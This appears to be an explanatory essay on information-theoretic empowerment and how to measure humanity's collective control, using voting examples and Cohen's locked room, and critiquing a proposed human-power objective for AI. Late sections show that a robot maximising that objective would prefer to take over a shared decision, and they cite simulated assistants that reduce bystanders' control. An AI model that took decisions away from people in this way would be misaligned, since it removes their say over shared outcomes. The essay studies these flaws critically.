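# Measuring the empowerment of humanity as a group agent

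## Empowerment as a measure of one agent's control

Empowerment measures how much an agent's actions can change what that agent will experience next. *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2005) introduced it for robots and simulated animals, as a single measure that would fit any creature or machine without a description of its goals. The paper's examples include money, which lets a person take up more activities; high rank, which gives a chimpanzee more choice of mates; and a good position in the board game Othello, which leaves a player with many moves. In each case the agent could do many different things, and empowerment measures this range of possibilities in the units of information theory, the mathematics of communication.

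Most of the work since then concerns one agent at a time. Peoples, states and perhaps humanity as a whole also shape their futures, so we can ask how much control they have. Empowerment is hard to apply to them because the members of a population choose separately, often fail to coordinate, and may not form an agent at all. Readers need some familiarity with the single-agent case to see exactly where the difficulty starts.

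### Bits, mutual information and channel capacity

A bit is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Two such questions can distinguish four possibilities and three can distinguish eight, so the number of bits is the base-2 logarithm of the number of equally likely possibilities. Bits can also measure control. An agent that can reliably choose between two outcomes, and can tell them apart, has one bit of control.

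Mutual information expresses how much one thing reveals about another. Suppose a sender picks a signal $X$ and a receiver sees $Y$, perhaps with some noise added on the way. Before looking, the receiver is uncertain about $X$ by a certain number of bits, the entropy $H(X)$. After looking, some uncertainty $H(X|Y)$ may remain. Mutual information is the difference between them:

$$I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X|Y)$$

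If the signal always arrives intact, the receiver has no uncertainty left about what was sent, so the information gained equals the signal's full entropy. Noise can reduce this amount, to zero if the received signal is independent of the one sent.

The sender's habits affect this number too. Someone who transmits the same signal every day conveys no information, however good the line, because the receiver already knew what was coming. Channel capacity removes the effect of habit. It is the most mutual information the sender could achieve by choosing signals in the best possible proportions:

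$$C = \max_{p(x)} I(X;Y)$$

The channel is a table of probabilities that gives, for each signal, the chance of each thing the receiver might see. Its capacity depends only on this table, and standard algorithms can compute the capacity from it.

### Actions as signals

Klyubin and colleagues treated acting as a kind of sending. The agent's actions are the signal, the world is the line, and the agent's own sensor, read some steps later, is the receiver. Write $A_t^n$ for a sequence of $n$ actions that begins at time $t$, and $S_{t+n}$ for what the sensor reads when the sequence is over. Empowerment is then the capacity of the channel between the two, that is, the maximum, over all probability distributions of action sequences, of the mutual information between the actions and the later sensor state:

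$$\mathfrak{E} = \max_{p(a_t^n)} I(A_t^n; S_{t+n})$$

Suppose a person has a panel of four buttons, each of which lights its own lamp. The lit lamp shows which button they pressed, so their empowerment is $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits, reached by pressing each button with equal probability. If all four buttons light the same lamp, the lamp reveals nothing about which one they pressed, and their empowerment is 0. If two buttons light one lamp and two light another, it is 1 bit. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) explain in *Empowerment*, their review of the early work, that in a world without chance, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of distinguishable states the agent can reach, regardless of how many actions it has.

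Chance makes the sum a little longer. Take a switch with two positions, on and off, and suppose that a quarter of the time it does the opposite of what the person chose. If the person chooses each position half the time, the lamp is on half the time, and its entropy is 1 bit. Knowing the person's choice does not settle what the lamp will do. The uncertainty that remains is

$$0.25 \log_2 4 + 0.75 \log_2 \tfrac{4}{3} \approx 0.50 + 0.31 = 0.81 \text{ bits},$$

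which leaves about 0.19 bits of empowerment. That may look harsh for a switch that works three times out of four. But a switch that worked half the time would give no control whatever, since its lamp would be a coin toss, and three-quarters is only halfway from there to perfect. The manner of failing counts as well. If the faulty switch lit a red warning lamp instead of reversing the choice, the person would always know whether the action had worked, and the capacity would be 0.75 bits. The failure rate is the same and the control is about four times as large.

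Empowerment depends on what the agent could do. A person who presses only the first button on the four-lamp panel still has 2 bits, because the maximum runs over every way of using the panel. Some researchers prefer to compute the mutual information under the agents' actual behaviour. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) calls this quantity "effective empowerment", and by that measure the same person scores 0. The channel must also be causal. Its probabilities must describe what happens when somebody sets the action, and Salge and colleagues require the analyst to rule out any common cause of action and outcome. Carrying an umbrella, for example, is correlated with rain but has no influence on it.

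An agent's empowerment also depends on what its sensor records. In one of the 2005 experiments, an agent on an infinite grid can stay put or move to one of four neighbouring cells at each step. After one step it can be in any of five positions, so its empowerment is $\log_2 5 \approx 2.32$ bits. Over five steps it can reach 61 positions, which gives 5.93 bits. Klyubin and colleagues then added a box that the agent could push. When the sensor reported the box's position, empowerment rose as high as 7.79 bits near the box, because the agent could produce many combinations of its own position and the box's. Empowerment stayed at 5.93 bits everywhere if the sensor left the box out, even though the agent could still push it.

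The time horizon matters in a similar way. In a maze of a hundred cells, an agent that looks one step ahead scores between 1 and 2.32 bits, depending on the walls around it. With enough steps, it can reach every cell from any other, so every position scores $\log_2 100$, about 6.6 bits, and the measure no longer distinguishes the middle of the maze from a dead end. An engineer chooses the sensor and the horizon when building a robot, but for a country, somebody would have to decide which outcomes to record and whether to look ahead one year or fifty, and either choice could change the result.

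Empowerment also doesn't depend on what outcomes are worth to anyone. A console with a thousand settings that change only the pattern on a screen scores higher than a working heating switch. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, object that channel capacity has no clear interpretation in terms of the goals a person could attain, and they base their measure of individual power on attainable goals. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, construct environments in which the arrangement with the highest empowerment gives a person influence only over details that serve none of the goals under consideration. They also show that a person's power to attain goals sets a minimum for that person's empowerment. In their simulations of random one-step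 environments, empowerment and the goal-based scores tended to rise together, but the same state ranked best on both only about as often as a coin flip would predict. So a person can have high empowerment and no influence over anything they care about, while zero empowerment is bad by either measure.

### Three assumptions that a population breaks

The definition assumes that one agent sets the whole input distribution. It takes the maximum over all probability distributions on action sequences, including those in which the second action depends on the first. But each member of a population controls only the distribution over their own actions. When people choose independently, the probability of any combination of their actions is the product of the separate probabilities, which rules out many distributions a single agent could choose. Capdepuy, Polani and Nehaniv (2012), in *Perception-Action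 Loops of Multiple Agents*, worked this out for two agents acting on the same environment, and distinguished their capacity when they must choose independently from their capacity when they can correlate their choices.

Another assumption is that only one agent acts. Salge and colleagues note that several actuators can always be treated as a single variable in the formula, which is right for a person with two hands, because the same person moves both. When the hands belong to different people, each person's actions become part of the circumstances in which the others act. Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, write that the single-agent formulation "does not extend directly to multiple interacting agents". In their version, every agent treats the others' actions as noise that lowers its capacity to shape its own future.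 Neighbours can also raise an agent's capacity. *Why collective behaviours self-organise to criticality* (2024) models many interacting sites, each in one of two states. A site has the most empowerment, 1 bit, when all its neighbours are in the same state, because its action then makes a noticeable difference to what it senses next. It has none when its neighbours' states mean that it will sense the same thing whatever it does, even though the same actions are available to it.

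The formula also requires a single sensor that receives the result and belongs to the agent that acted. A population has as many sensors as members, each with a partial view, and it learns about most of its large-scale effects through statistics and the news. Capdepuy and colleagues avoid this difficulty by assuming that every agent perceives the full state of the environment. Shah and colleagues give each agent its own sensor, since each agent in their model seeks to control only its own future. Both simplifications are reasonable, but they lead to different measures for a whole people. A single public record of outcomes would credit a people with influence that its members might never notice, while separate records for each member could omit a shared outcome such as the state of the oceans.

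### Joint action

Applying the formula to a population requires a replacement for the single agent's action. The usual candidate is the joint action, the combination of everyone's individual actions at one time. Three voters with two options each have eight possible joint actions, and thirty-three people with two options each have about 8.6 billion. People can perform a joint action without coordinating or even noticing each other, as strangers crossing a square do.

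With the joint action as input, the formula again has one variable on each side. *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Social Empowerment for Coordination and Communication* (2020) uses the joint action this way for teams of artificial agents, and offers the result as a measure of their "collective empowerment if seen as a single organism". Seeing a team as a single organism raises two separate difficulties.

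One obstacle is coordination. To bring about a particular joint action on purpose, people have to match their choices. Capdepuy and colleagues point out that no agent can know what another is doing at the same instant unless both draw on a common source, such as a signal or an earlier agreement. Without one, each person chooses alone, and the group may never deliberately produce a combination that is open to it in theory.

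Another question is whether the group is an agent that can have control. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausible goals and reliably achieve them, and allows that a collective can have it, provided it has some way of deciding on goals. A crowd leaving a stadium has a great effect on its surroundings but no way of deciding on goals, so it is doubtful that the empowerment calculated from its joint actions measures anyone's control.

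### Why the question arises now

For years this was a technical matter for people who study robots and animal groups, but two developments in artificial intelligence have given it wider importance.

The first is the worry that people may gradually lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI takes over work that now depends on people. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) write that any effective response has to detect and quantify this loss. They concede that this is hard, partly because many of the systems involved have no external reference point to measure them against. On their account, the loss could happen without a power grab by machines or anyone else, as companies, governments and individuals each follow their own incentives and the effects accumulate. Unlike a coup, it would have no clear date, so people might learn of it only by comparison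 with an earlier measurement.

The second is that some researchers want to build measures of human power into AI systems as objectives. This appeals to them because an assistant need not guess what its user wants. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) describes such a method for language models that help people write text and code. The method trains the assistant to fill in the predictable parts, such as boilerplate code, and to leave the important design decisions to the person.

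This suits a setting with one assistant and one user, which most such work has studied. Yang and colleagues trained assistants in small simulated grid worlds, with the user's empowerment as one of the objectives, and measured the effect on a bystander the assistant was not serving. Depending on the conditions, the bystander had less empowerment than under a reference assistant in 27 to 96 per cent of the randomly generated worlds. These percentages describe simulated people in grid worlds and are not estimates for offices or hospitals, but the experiments show that an assistant can unintentionally take influence from one person while giving it to another.

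Heitzig and Potham go further and propose an objective for an AI system that serves a whole population. They depart from the 2005 measure partly because it does not account for aggregation across several humans. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues want a formal measure of human power for the sake of AI safety, but they do not claim that any of the quantities they study would be a safe objective by itself. Their caution seems right, because an error in a measure used as an objective would affect what the system does, whereas an error in a monitoring statistic would mislead the people who read it.

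In the grid worlds, the loss showed up in a particular individual's score. In a harder case, a group loses control over a shared outcome while each member can still do everything they could do before. A measure of individual empowerment alone might then show no change. The question is therefore whether anyone can measure collective control when this happens.

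## How a group can lose control while each member keeps every option

Even a group of two can lose control this way. The first three examples below are about voting, and the fourth is a well-known one from political philosophy. The figures in bits are original calculations, and most are short enough to check by hand.

### Parity

Ana and Ben live on opposite sides of a square. Each has a lamp at home that only they can switch. Each also votes yes or no on a third lamp in the middle of the square. That lamp comes on if their votes differ and stays off if they match, so the outcome is the parity of the votes (whether the number of yes votes is odd or even). Both can see all three lamps.

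Together they can produce any of the 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations of the three lamps, so the pair has $\log_2 8 = 3$ bits of control.

Ana's own control depends on what Ben does. Suppose she doesn't know how he will vote, and he is equally likely to vote yes or no. The shared lamp then comes on half the time whichever way she votes, so it carries no information about her vote, and her vote gives her 0 bits. The lamp at home gives her 1 bit, so she has 1 bit in all, and by the same reasoning so does Ben.

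Now a machine takes over the shared lamp and sets it regardless of the votes. Ana and Ben still have 1 bit each, from their lamps at home. But together they can choose among only 2 × 2 = 4 combinations, which is 2 bits. The pair has lost a third of its control, yet measuring each person separately before and after would show no difference.

Neither vote alone affects the chance that the lamp comes on, but the two together determine it. This doesn't depend on any agreement between the voters, since the capacity that Capdepuy and colleagues define for agents who choose independently is also 3 bits here. Separate fair coin tosses make all eight combinations equally likely. The same holds with more voters. If the lamp depended on the parity of a hundred people's votes, any ninety-nine of them acting together would have no influence over the chance that it comes on while the hundredth tossed a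 coin.

### Majority

Few real bodies decide by parity, so consider 101 people who vote yes or no and decide by majority. Suppose again that each person regards the other votes as fair coin tosses. A voter is pivotal, meaning that their vote alone decides the result, only when the other hundred split fifty to fifty. The probability of that is

$$\binom{100}{50} \Big/ 2^{100} \approx 0.080$$

When the others don't split evenly, the result is equally likely to go either way whatever this voter does. So the result matches the voter's choice with probability 0.0796 + 0.9204/2 = 0.5398. The uncertainty that remains about the result, once we know the vote, is

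$$0.5398 \log_2 \tfrac{1}{0.5398} + 0.4602 \log_2 \tfrac{1}{0.4602} \approx 0.9954 \text{ bits},$$

and this leaves about 0.0046 bits of influence. Multiplying by 101 gives a total of about 0.46 bits. The group as a whole has 1 bit, since its members can produce either result.

If a machine now decides the matter, the group loses its whole bit and each voter loses less than a two-hundredth of a bit. Unlike in the parity case, each voter does lose some influence, but the loss shrinks as the electorate grows. With a large number $n$ of voters, the chance of being pivotal is about $\sqrt{2/\pi n}$, and a small chance $p$ of being pivotal is worth about $p^2/(2\ln 2)$ bits, so each voter's influence is about $0.46/n$ bits. In an electorate of a million, that is roughly half a millionth of a bit, while the electorate still has 1 bit to lose. The sum over all voters stays near 0.46 bits however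 many there are, so adding people doesn't close the gap between that sum and the group's 1 bit.

These numbers also depend on the coin tosses being fair. If each of the other hundred people votes yes with probability 0.6, the chance of an even split falls from 0.080 to about 0.010, though the electorate can still produce either result.

### Unanimity

A council of ten can pass a measure only if all ten vote yes, and every member habitually votes no. The measure fails whatever any one member does, so each member has zero influence over the result. Any nine members acting together would also have zero influence, as long as the tenth kept voting no. All ten together could pass the measure, so the council as a whole has 1 bit of influence.

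If the council loses the decision, each member's influence remains at zero, while the council's falls from 1 bit to 0. The effective empowerment that Yang and colleagues compute from actual behaviour would not reveal the loss either. It would be 0 bits for the whole council before and after, since the council always voted no. Only a measure of what the ten *could* do registers the change. The loss seems to matter even for a council that never says yes, because members who vote no out of habit may change their minds when circumstances change, and before the takeover this would have made a difference. The 1 bit figure depends on all ten being able to change together, though, which is harder to establish.

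### Cohen's locked room

The philosopher G. A. Cohen described a case with a similar structure in *The Structure of Proletarian Unfreedom* (1983). Ten people are in a room with one locked door and one key. Any of them can use the key to leave, but after one person goes through, the door shuts for good. Cohen supposes that nobody leaves. Each person is then free to go, because none of the others stands in the way, but the ten are not free to go together. Cohen called this collective unfreedom.

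Ten people are in a locked room that will let out any one of them but no more, and another ten are in a room with an open door. In either room, a person can leave or stay as long as the other nine stay put, so each individual has 1 bit of empowerment. In the open room, each person can leave or stay whatever the others do, so the group has $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ possible outcomes, or 10 bits. In the locked room, either nobody leaves or exactly one of the ten does, so the group has only eleven possible outcomes, or $\log_2 11 \approx 3.5$ bits. The group in the locked room therefore has about 6.5 fewer bits, although individual empowerment is the same in both rooms.

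Cohen used the room to illustrate the position of workers under capitalism. Defenders of capitalism argue that workers aren't forced to remain workers, since any of them can work hard, save and set up in business. Cohen accepted much of this. He thought there were more ways out of the working class than workers trying to take them, so each worker was free to leave. George Brenkert challenged that step, and Cohen (1985) restated and defended it in *Are workers forced to sell their labor power?* But Cohen held that each worker's freedom depends on most of the others not using theirs. If enough of them tried to leave, the ways out would close, and individuals would then be unfree too. He concluded that the working class is "collectively unfree, an imprisoned class". Ehring (2020), in *Are Workers Forced to Work?*, reads this as a claim about two senses of "proletariat", in which workers are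 forced to sell their labour as a body but need not be forced as individuals. On this reading, Cohen can agree with both sides of the dispute.

### The dispute over collective unfreedom

*Against Cohen On Proletarian Unfreedom* (John Gray, 1988) set out to answer three of Cohen's arguments, one of which was about collective unfreedom. Gray, who thought that capitalist institutions best promote freedom, offered the telephone as a counter-example. The subscribers to a telephone network can't all make calls at once, and nobody concludes that they are an unfree class. The example has some force because such structures are so common. Gray records that Cohen agreed with Jon Elster's remark that they "pervade social life". Roads, banks and doctors' surgeries all depend on most people staying away most of the time.

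Counting in bits makes this less troubling. Suppose ten subscribers share a network that can carry three outside calls at a time. There is 1 combination with nobody calling, and there are 10 with one caller, 45 with two and 120 with three, for a total of 176, or about 7.5 bits. A network that everyone could use at once would give them 10 bits, and having no telephones would give them 0. The subscribers have less collective control than they might, but a good deal more than they would without the network. The same goes for the locked room, where the ten people have 6.5 bits fewer than in an open room and 3.5 bits more than in one with no key. So whether the group has lost anything depends on what we compare its situation with, and we can't settle that by arithmetic. Gray's example is a good objection to the claim that every limit on joint action makes people unfree, but a much weaker objection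 to measuring the limit.

Other critics accept that something is wrong in the locked room but would describe it as a loss to individuals. In *Does collective unfreedom matter?* (Schmidt, 2020), Andreas Schmidt uses "Individualism" for the general view that how free a society is depends only on how free its members are. He gives several reasons for keeping this view, including that freedom is valuable because it is valuable for individuals, and that liberals have long been wary of restricting a person in the name of a collective's freedom. He also points out that a person belongs to a class, perhaps a church, and the set of everyone with the same surname, and that it is hard to say which of these groups' freedoms should count. Any measure of collective control has the same problem, since one can compute the joint capacity of the people who share a surname as easily as that of a parliament.

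The philosophers Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer have developed detailed, individualist ways of measuring freedom. Both count sets of options that a person can exercise together, because a list of separate options can miss a loss of freedom. When a gunman says "your money or your life", his victim can still keep the money and can still stay alive, but can no longer do both. Something very similar happens to Ana and Ben as a pair, who keep their separate options but have fewer combinations available.

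Carter uses the idea to explain why workers are less free than owners even if each can leave the working class. Leaving usually takes long hours and austere living, which rule out many other things a person might have done at the same time. Carter also gives less weight to options that a person is less likely to have, and a worker is less likely to succeed in becoming an owner than an owner is to remain one. This explanation seems right about workers, but as Schmidt points out, it doesn't help with the locked room, where we stipulated that nobody else leaves, so each prisoner's chance of getting out is as good as in the open room.

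In *The Quality of Freedom* (2003), Kramer mainly aims to show that we can measure each person's overall freedom and each society's aggregate freedom. He distinguishes options by their effects on others. Someone who moves from the open room to the locked one loses the option of leaving without trapping anybody, and gains the option of leaving and trapping nine people. Kramer's measure takes account of the value of options as well as their number, and being able to leave without doing serious harm is worth more. So although the two changes might cancel out by number alone, each prisoner is less free in the locked room, and the society of prisoners is less free because its members are.

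If Kramer is right, the two rooms offer the same number of options but not the same ones, so no prisoner quite keeps every option. Empowerment doesn't capture this difference, even when a prisoner can see what happens to the others, because each room has two distinguishable outcomes and so gives 1 bit.

Schmidt thinks this covers only half of what is wrong. To separate the halves, he imagines a room in which nine of the ten prisoners are guilty and would serve their just sentences if the door closed. The tenth is innocent, would be locked up for life, and cannot leave for two hours. When the innocent prisoner leaves, nothing bad happens to anyone, so there is little to object to on Kramer's account. But for those two hours, the prisoner's liberty depends on none of the other nine deciding to leave.

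Schmidt's own solution draws on the republican tradition in political philosophy, particularly the work of Philip Pettit. On this view, a person is unfree to the extent that someone else has unchecked power to interfere with their choices, even if the other person never uses it. Each prisoner in Cohen's room has such power over the other nine. A prisoner could escape the others' power by walking out, but this would imprison everybody else, and Schmidt thinks that consequence is too serious for the option to count as real control. In the open room, nobody has this power. The telephone network also fits the account, because one subscriber has almost no power over another's calls and the network gives everyone more options than they would otherwise have.

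This diagnosis of Cohen's room is persuasive, but it needs a person who could take the options away. If a timer took over the lamp in the square, Ana and Ben would lose the same bit without anyone dominating them. Schmidt also mentions an objection by Frank Hindriks, who argues that only a collective able to make decisions can be free or unfree. Cohen's ten prisoners cannot decide anything as a group, so on Hindriks's view the 3.5 bits would measure how many things could happen in the room, not anyone's freedom.

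### What the others are doing

In each of these cases, the claim that no individual has lost anything depends on an assumption about how the others behave. In the parity case, the assumption was that Ben's vote is noise. If Ana instead knows how he will vote, she can control the shared lamp, so she has 2 bits of empowerment, one from the lamp at home and one from the lamp in the square. After the machine takes over she has 1, so her measured loss is one bit instead of zero.

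Capdepuy and colleagues define individual rates in two ways, conditioning either on the other agent's action, as if it were known, or only on information that both agents share. Suppose Ben votes according to a signal that Ana can also see, such as the colour of the morning's newspaper. Ana then has 2 bits, and Ben, whose vote now adds no information beyond the signal, has 1. The sum is 3 bits, the same as the pair's total. This agrees with a general result in the paper that shared information can raise what individuals can contribute, but not what the two contribute together beyond the shared information itself.

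Knowing the other votes also changes the majority case. A voter who knew the other hundred votes would have 1 bit of influence when those votes split evenly and 0 otherwise, or 0.080 bits on average. That is about seventeen times the figure for a voter who doesn't know them. Summed over all 101 voters, it comes to about 8 bits, though the group controls only 1. So the sum of individual influence is far above the group's control if voters know the other votes, and below it if they don't.

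In the unanimity and locked-room cases, holding the others' behaviour fixed hides the loss. A council member whose nine colleagues now all vote yes has 1 bit of empowerment, and loses it if the council loses the decision. In Cohen's room, each prisoner's empowerment matches that in the open room only while the other nine stay. Braham (2006), in *Measuring specific freedom*, measures a person's freedom to do something as the probability that they would succeed, given how the interaction is set up. If the other nine are certain to stay, a prisoner who tries to leave will succeed with probability 1 in either room. If each of the nine instead has an independent one-in-ten chance of having left first, the probability drops to $0.9^9 \approx 0.39$ in the locked room and remains 1 in the open one.

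The loss can be found in these cases by looking at other circumstances, and there is a general reason for this. Suppose a shared outcome depends only on what the members do, and the group can bring about at least two different results. If we start from a joint action that leads to one result and change one person's action at a time until we reach a joint action that leads to another, the result must change at some step. The person whose action changed at that step is pivotal, given what everyone else is doing at that point. So when a group loses *all* control over such an outcome, at least one member loses some influence in some possible circumstance, though that circumstance may be very unlikely, like nine habitual no-voters all saying yes.

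When a group loses only part of its control, there may be no such trace. Ana, Ben and a third neighbour, Cleo, each have one switch, and there are two lamps. The left lamp is on when Ana's and Ben's switches are in different positions, and the right lamp is on when Ben's and Cleo's are. Together they can produce all four combinations of the lamps, which is 2 bits. Then an electrician removes one lamp and wires the other to come on when an odd number of switches are up, which leaves the group with 1 bit. Both before and after the rewiring, a person who knows the positions of the other two switches can change the lamps by flipping their own, whatever those positions are, and so has 1 bit. If the other two switches are set by coin tosses instead, each person has 0 bits before and after.

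The group has lost half its control, but each individual's figure is unchanged under both ways of treating the others. Measuring people in pairs is enough to find the loss here. With Cleo's switch in a known position, Ana and Ben together could produce four combinations of the lamps before the electrician came, but only two afterwards.

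## Adding up the power of individuals

One view is that a population has no power beyond the power of its members. People who hold this view can agree that parliaments and majorities matter, because these change what particular people can do. But on this view, if we know how much power each person has, we can work out the population's power without any further facts about groups. Heitzig and Potham have turned this idea into a formula. They want an objective for an AI system, which they call a robot, that serves many people without knowing or guessing what any of them wants. Individualism is one of their starting principles, so they don't have to decide which sets of people, such as those who share a surname, count as groups. They calculate each person's power from that person's chances of attaining particular goals, and then everyone's power from the power of each person.

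### One person's power

Heitzig and Potham treat a goal as the set of world states in which a person would consider it attained. For example, a goal might be that the lamp in the square is on. Since the robot doesn't know anyone's goals, it considers a wide range of possible ones and uses a model of how each person would behave if they had a given goal.

A person's capability for a goal, $C$, is 1 if the world is already in one of the goal's states, and 0 if everything has ended somewhere else. In any other state, it is the average capability over the possible next states, multiplied by a discount factor between 0 and 1:

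$$C_h^g(s) = \gamma_h\, \mathbb{E}\big[C_h^g(s')\big]$$

Here $h$ is the person, $g$ is the goal, $s$ is the current state and $s'$ is the next state. Working backwards from the end gives the probability that the person will reach the goal, reduced a little for each step of delay.

The average includes people's mistakes, so extra options can do harm. Suppose someone picks the item they want 95 per cent of the time from a menu of two, and less reliably as the menu grows. In one of the paper's models, the best menu for this person has about eighteen items, from which they would choose correctly about half the time. A robot that maximised channel capacity would instead offer as many items as possible.

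Individual power $I$ combines a person's capabilities across all the possible goals:

$$I_h(s) = \log_2 \sum_g C_h^g(s)^{\zeta}$$

Someone who can attain any one of $k$ goals with certainty has $\log_2 k$ bits, the same as the empowerment of a person with $k$ buttons that each light a different lamp. The exponent $\zeta$ (zeta), which is greater than 1, penalises unreliability. With $\zeta = 2$, a person who can attain either of two goals with certainty has 1 bit, while a person who would attain any one of four goals half the time has $\log_2(4 \times \tfrac14) = 0$ bits.

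Heitzig and Potham get this exponent from an axiom they call reliability preference, which says that moving capability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one increases a person's power. They argue that 2 is the natural value because it makes the scale symmetrical. A person who fully controls which of $k$ outcomes happens has $\log_2 k$ bits, while a person who faces the same $k$ outcomes, all equally likely whatever they do, has $-\log_2 k$. Heitzig and Potham suggest that in the second case the person is powerless and "nature" is all-powerful. If only one outcome is possible, the person has 0 bits, and nature has no power either.

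### From individuals to a population

The power of a whole population, $P$, is then

$$P(s) = -\log_2 \sum_h 2^{-\xi I_h(s)}$$

The parameter $\xi$ sets how strongly the measure favours people with little power. With $\xi = 1$, the formula adds up the reciprocals of $2^{I}$, the effective number of goals each person can attain. Two people with 2 bits each can attain four goals each, so the sum is ¼ + ¼ = ½ and $P$ is 1 bit. If one of them has 3 bits and the other 1, the sum is ⅛ + ½ = ⅝ and $P$ is about 0.68 bits. Each pair has 4 bits in total, but the equal pair scores higher.

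Heitzig and Potham derive this formula from a list of axioms. Individualism requires that $P$ depend only on the individual powers. Anonymity requires that it depend only on how many people have each amount of power, so the robot has no reason to favour anyone in particular. Inequality aversion, which they take from welfare economics, requires that $P$ rise when some power moves from a more powerful person to a less powerful one without reversing their order. Limited trade-off requires that some losses to one person be so large that no gain to an equally powerful person can make up for them.

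They want strong protection for the weak because their main worry is human disempowerment. In an earlier version of the work, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham (2025) write that they don't want the robot to concentrate power in the hands of a few. They connect limited trade-off to the idea of minimal individual rights. Inequality aversion means that each extra bit must add less than the one before, and limited trade-off means there must be a ceiling on what one person can add. Either of these axioms, together with the more technical ones, is enough to force the exponential form.

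The protection is easiest to see when a person loses their last bit of power. At $\xi = 1$, two people with 1 bit each give a sum of ½ + ½ = 1, so $P$ is 0. If one of them drops to 0 bits, that person alone contributes 1 to the sum, and $P$ is below 0 however much power the other gains. But at $\xi = 1$ this holds only when one other person gains. If three people have 1 bit each and one of them loses it while the other two rise to 3 bits, the sum falls from 1.5 to 1.25 and $P$ goes up. In general, if one person and $k$ others each start with 1 bit, $P$ falls when that person loses theirs, however much the others gain, as long as $k \le 2^\xi - 1$. For this to hold with eight billion others, $\xi$ would have to be about 33, and $P$ would then depend almost entirely on the least powerful people alive.

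Heitzig and Potham suggest thinking of $P$ as aggregate disempowerment with the sign reversed, which makes sense for an objective meant to prevent disempowerment. We shouldn't read it as the amount of control a population has, because with $\xi = 1$ it can never exceed the power of the least powerful person, and it falls whenever someone joins the population, unless the newcomer's power is infinite. A town of 1,024 people with 10 bits of power each scores 0, and two such towns together score −1. Heitzig and Potham also expect problems of population ethics in very large settings. A monitor comparing one population at two dates would have to correct for the change in size somehow.

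The full objective also combines $P$ over time and over uncertain futures, and the robot favours actions that lead to higher values but doesn't always choose the one with the highest value. So far, there is little evidence that this works in practice. In the 2025 version, Heitzig and Potham trained a robot in a small grid world where a locked door stood between a person and part of the grid. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. With only one person in the grid world, the experiment didn't test how the formula trades one person's power against another's.

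### Ana and Ben under this measure

Ana and Ben's votes jointly set the lamp in the square, and the measure gives Ana a surprising 0 bits of power. Her goals are the four combinations of her lamp at home and the lamp in the square. Heitzig and Potham average other people's behaviour over all the goals they might have, so Ben is equally likely to vote yes or no, and Ana gets the combination she wants half the time. With $\zeta = 2$ and no discounting, the sum over her four goals is 4 × (½)² = 1, and the base-2 logarithm of 1 is 0.

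Then the machine takes over and keeps the lamp in the square switched off. Two of Ana's goals are now impossible, but she can still achieve the other two with certainty because she controls the lamp at home. The sum is 2, so her power is 1 bit, and so is Ben's. With $\xi = 1$, $P$ rises from −1 to 0. Measured power has increased for both of them, even though the pair has lost a third of its control.

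Reliability preference causes this rise. It equals $\zeta - 1$ bits, so it is positive for every $\zeta$ the axioms allow and would be zero if $\zeta$ were 1.

One axiom, coverage, requires every state of the world to belong to at least one possible goal, including the state before the vote, which I left out of Ana's goals. Heitzig and Potham also set this axiom aside when they compare their measure with channel capacity, and their symmetry argument for $\zeta = 2$ needs negative values that the axiom rules out. If we add a separate goal for the starting state, Ana has already attained it, so her power goes from $\log_2 2 = 1$ bit to $\log_2 3 \approx 1.58$, which is still a rise, though a smaller one. We can also satisfy the axiom by saying that both lamps are off at the start and that this counts as attaining the goal "both off". Ana's power then goes from 0.81 bits to 1 if the machine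 holds the shared lamp off, and to 1.58 if it holds it on. I found a fall only after also removing her lamp at home. In that case, holding the shared lamp off takes her power from 0.32 bits to 0.

Majority votes have the same problem as parity. In a majority vote among 101 people who are equally likely to want either result, each voter gets the result they want about 54 per cent of the time. Leaving out the starting state again, the vote gives each of them $\log_2(2 \times 0.54^2) \approx -0.78$ bits. If a machine decides instead, each has 0 bits, so all 101 appear to gain. Losing the vote counts as a loss only for voters who were getting their way more than about 71 per cent of the time. That includes members of a committee of three, who get their way 75 per cent of the time, but not members of a committee of five, who do so 69 per cent of the time.

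Other people's free choices look like chance to any one person, and the measure counts chance as a loss of power. This is reasonable when the chance comes from a faulty switch, but in the square, the "nature" that makes Ana powerless is Ben. Silencing him makes her world more predictable without giving her any more say in it.

This would matter if a robot acted on the measure. Suppose it can leave the vote alone, give the shared lamp to Ana, or fix the lamp itself. If Ana controls the lamp, she has 2 bits and Ben has 0, so $P$ is about −0.32 at $\xi = 1$. Fixing the lamp gives 0 and ranks above both alternatives for any positive $\xi$.

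Defenders of the measure can reply that a capable robot would have better options, such as getting Ana and Ben to talk before they vote. When they want the same result, they can bring it about, and when they disagree, they can toss a coin. Each then gets their way three-quarters of the time, which gives each of them $\log_2(4 \times \tfrac{9}{16}) \approx 1.17$ bits, more than the 1 bit they have if the robot fixes the lamp. Heitzig and Potham expect their robot to improve collective decisions and moderate conflicts, though they describe this as an intuition. So the measure can favour shared control over a takeover, but only if people get what they want reliably enough. This is easy for two people who talk, but much harder for a large electorate whose members want opposite things.

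### Giving groups a power of their own

In a footnote, Heitzig and Potham mention an alternative: defining each group's collective power by how well it can attain collective goals, and then basing $P$ on the powers of all the groups. They don't develop it, but we can apply it to the lamps. Ana and Ben as a pair have eight possible goals, one for each combination of the three lamps. By acting together on a shared goal, they can attain any of the eight for certain, so the pair has 3 bits. After the takeover they can attain only four, so the pair has 2 bits, and the measure falls by 1 bit, as it should.

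The result depends on how we model the pair. If they shared a goal but voted without coordinating, they would set the lamp in the square correctly only half the time. The takeover would then raise their collective power from $\log_2(8 \times \tfrac14) = 1$ bit to 2 bits, the same odd result as before. A robot that used collective power as its measure would need to know what a group would do if it had a goal, and for most groups nobody knows this.

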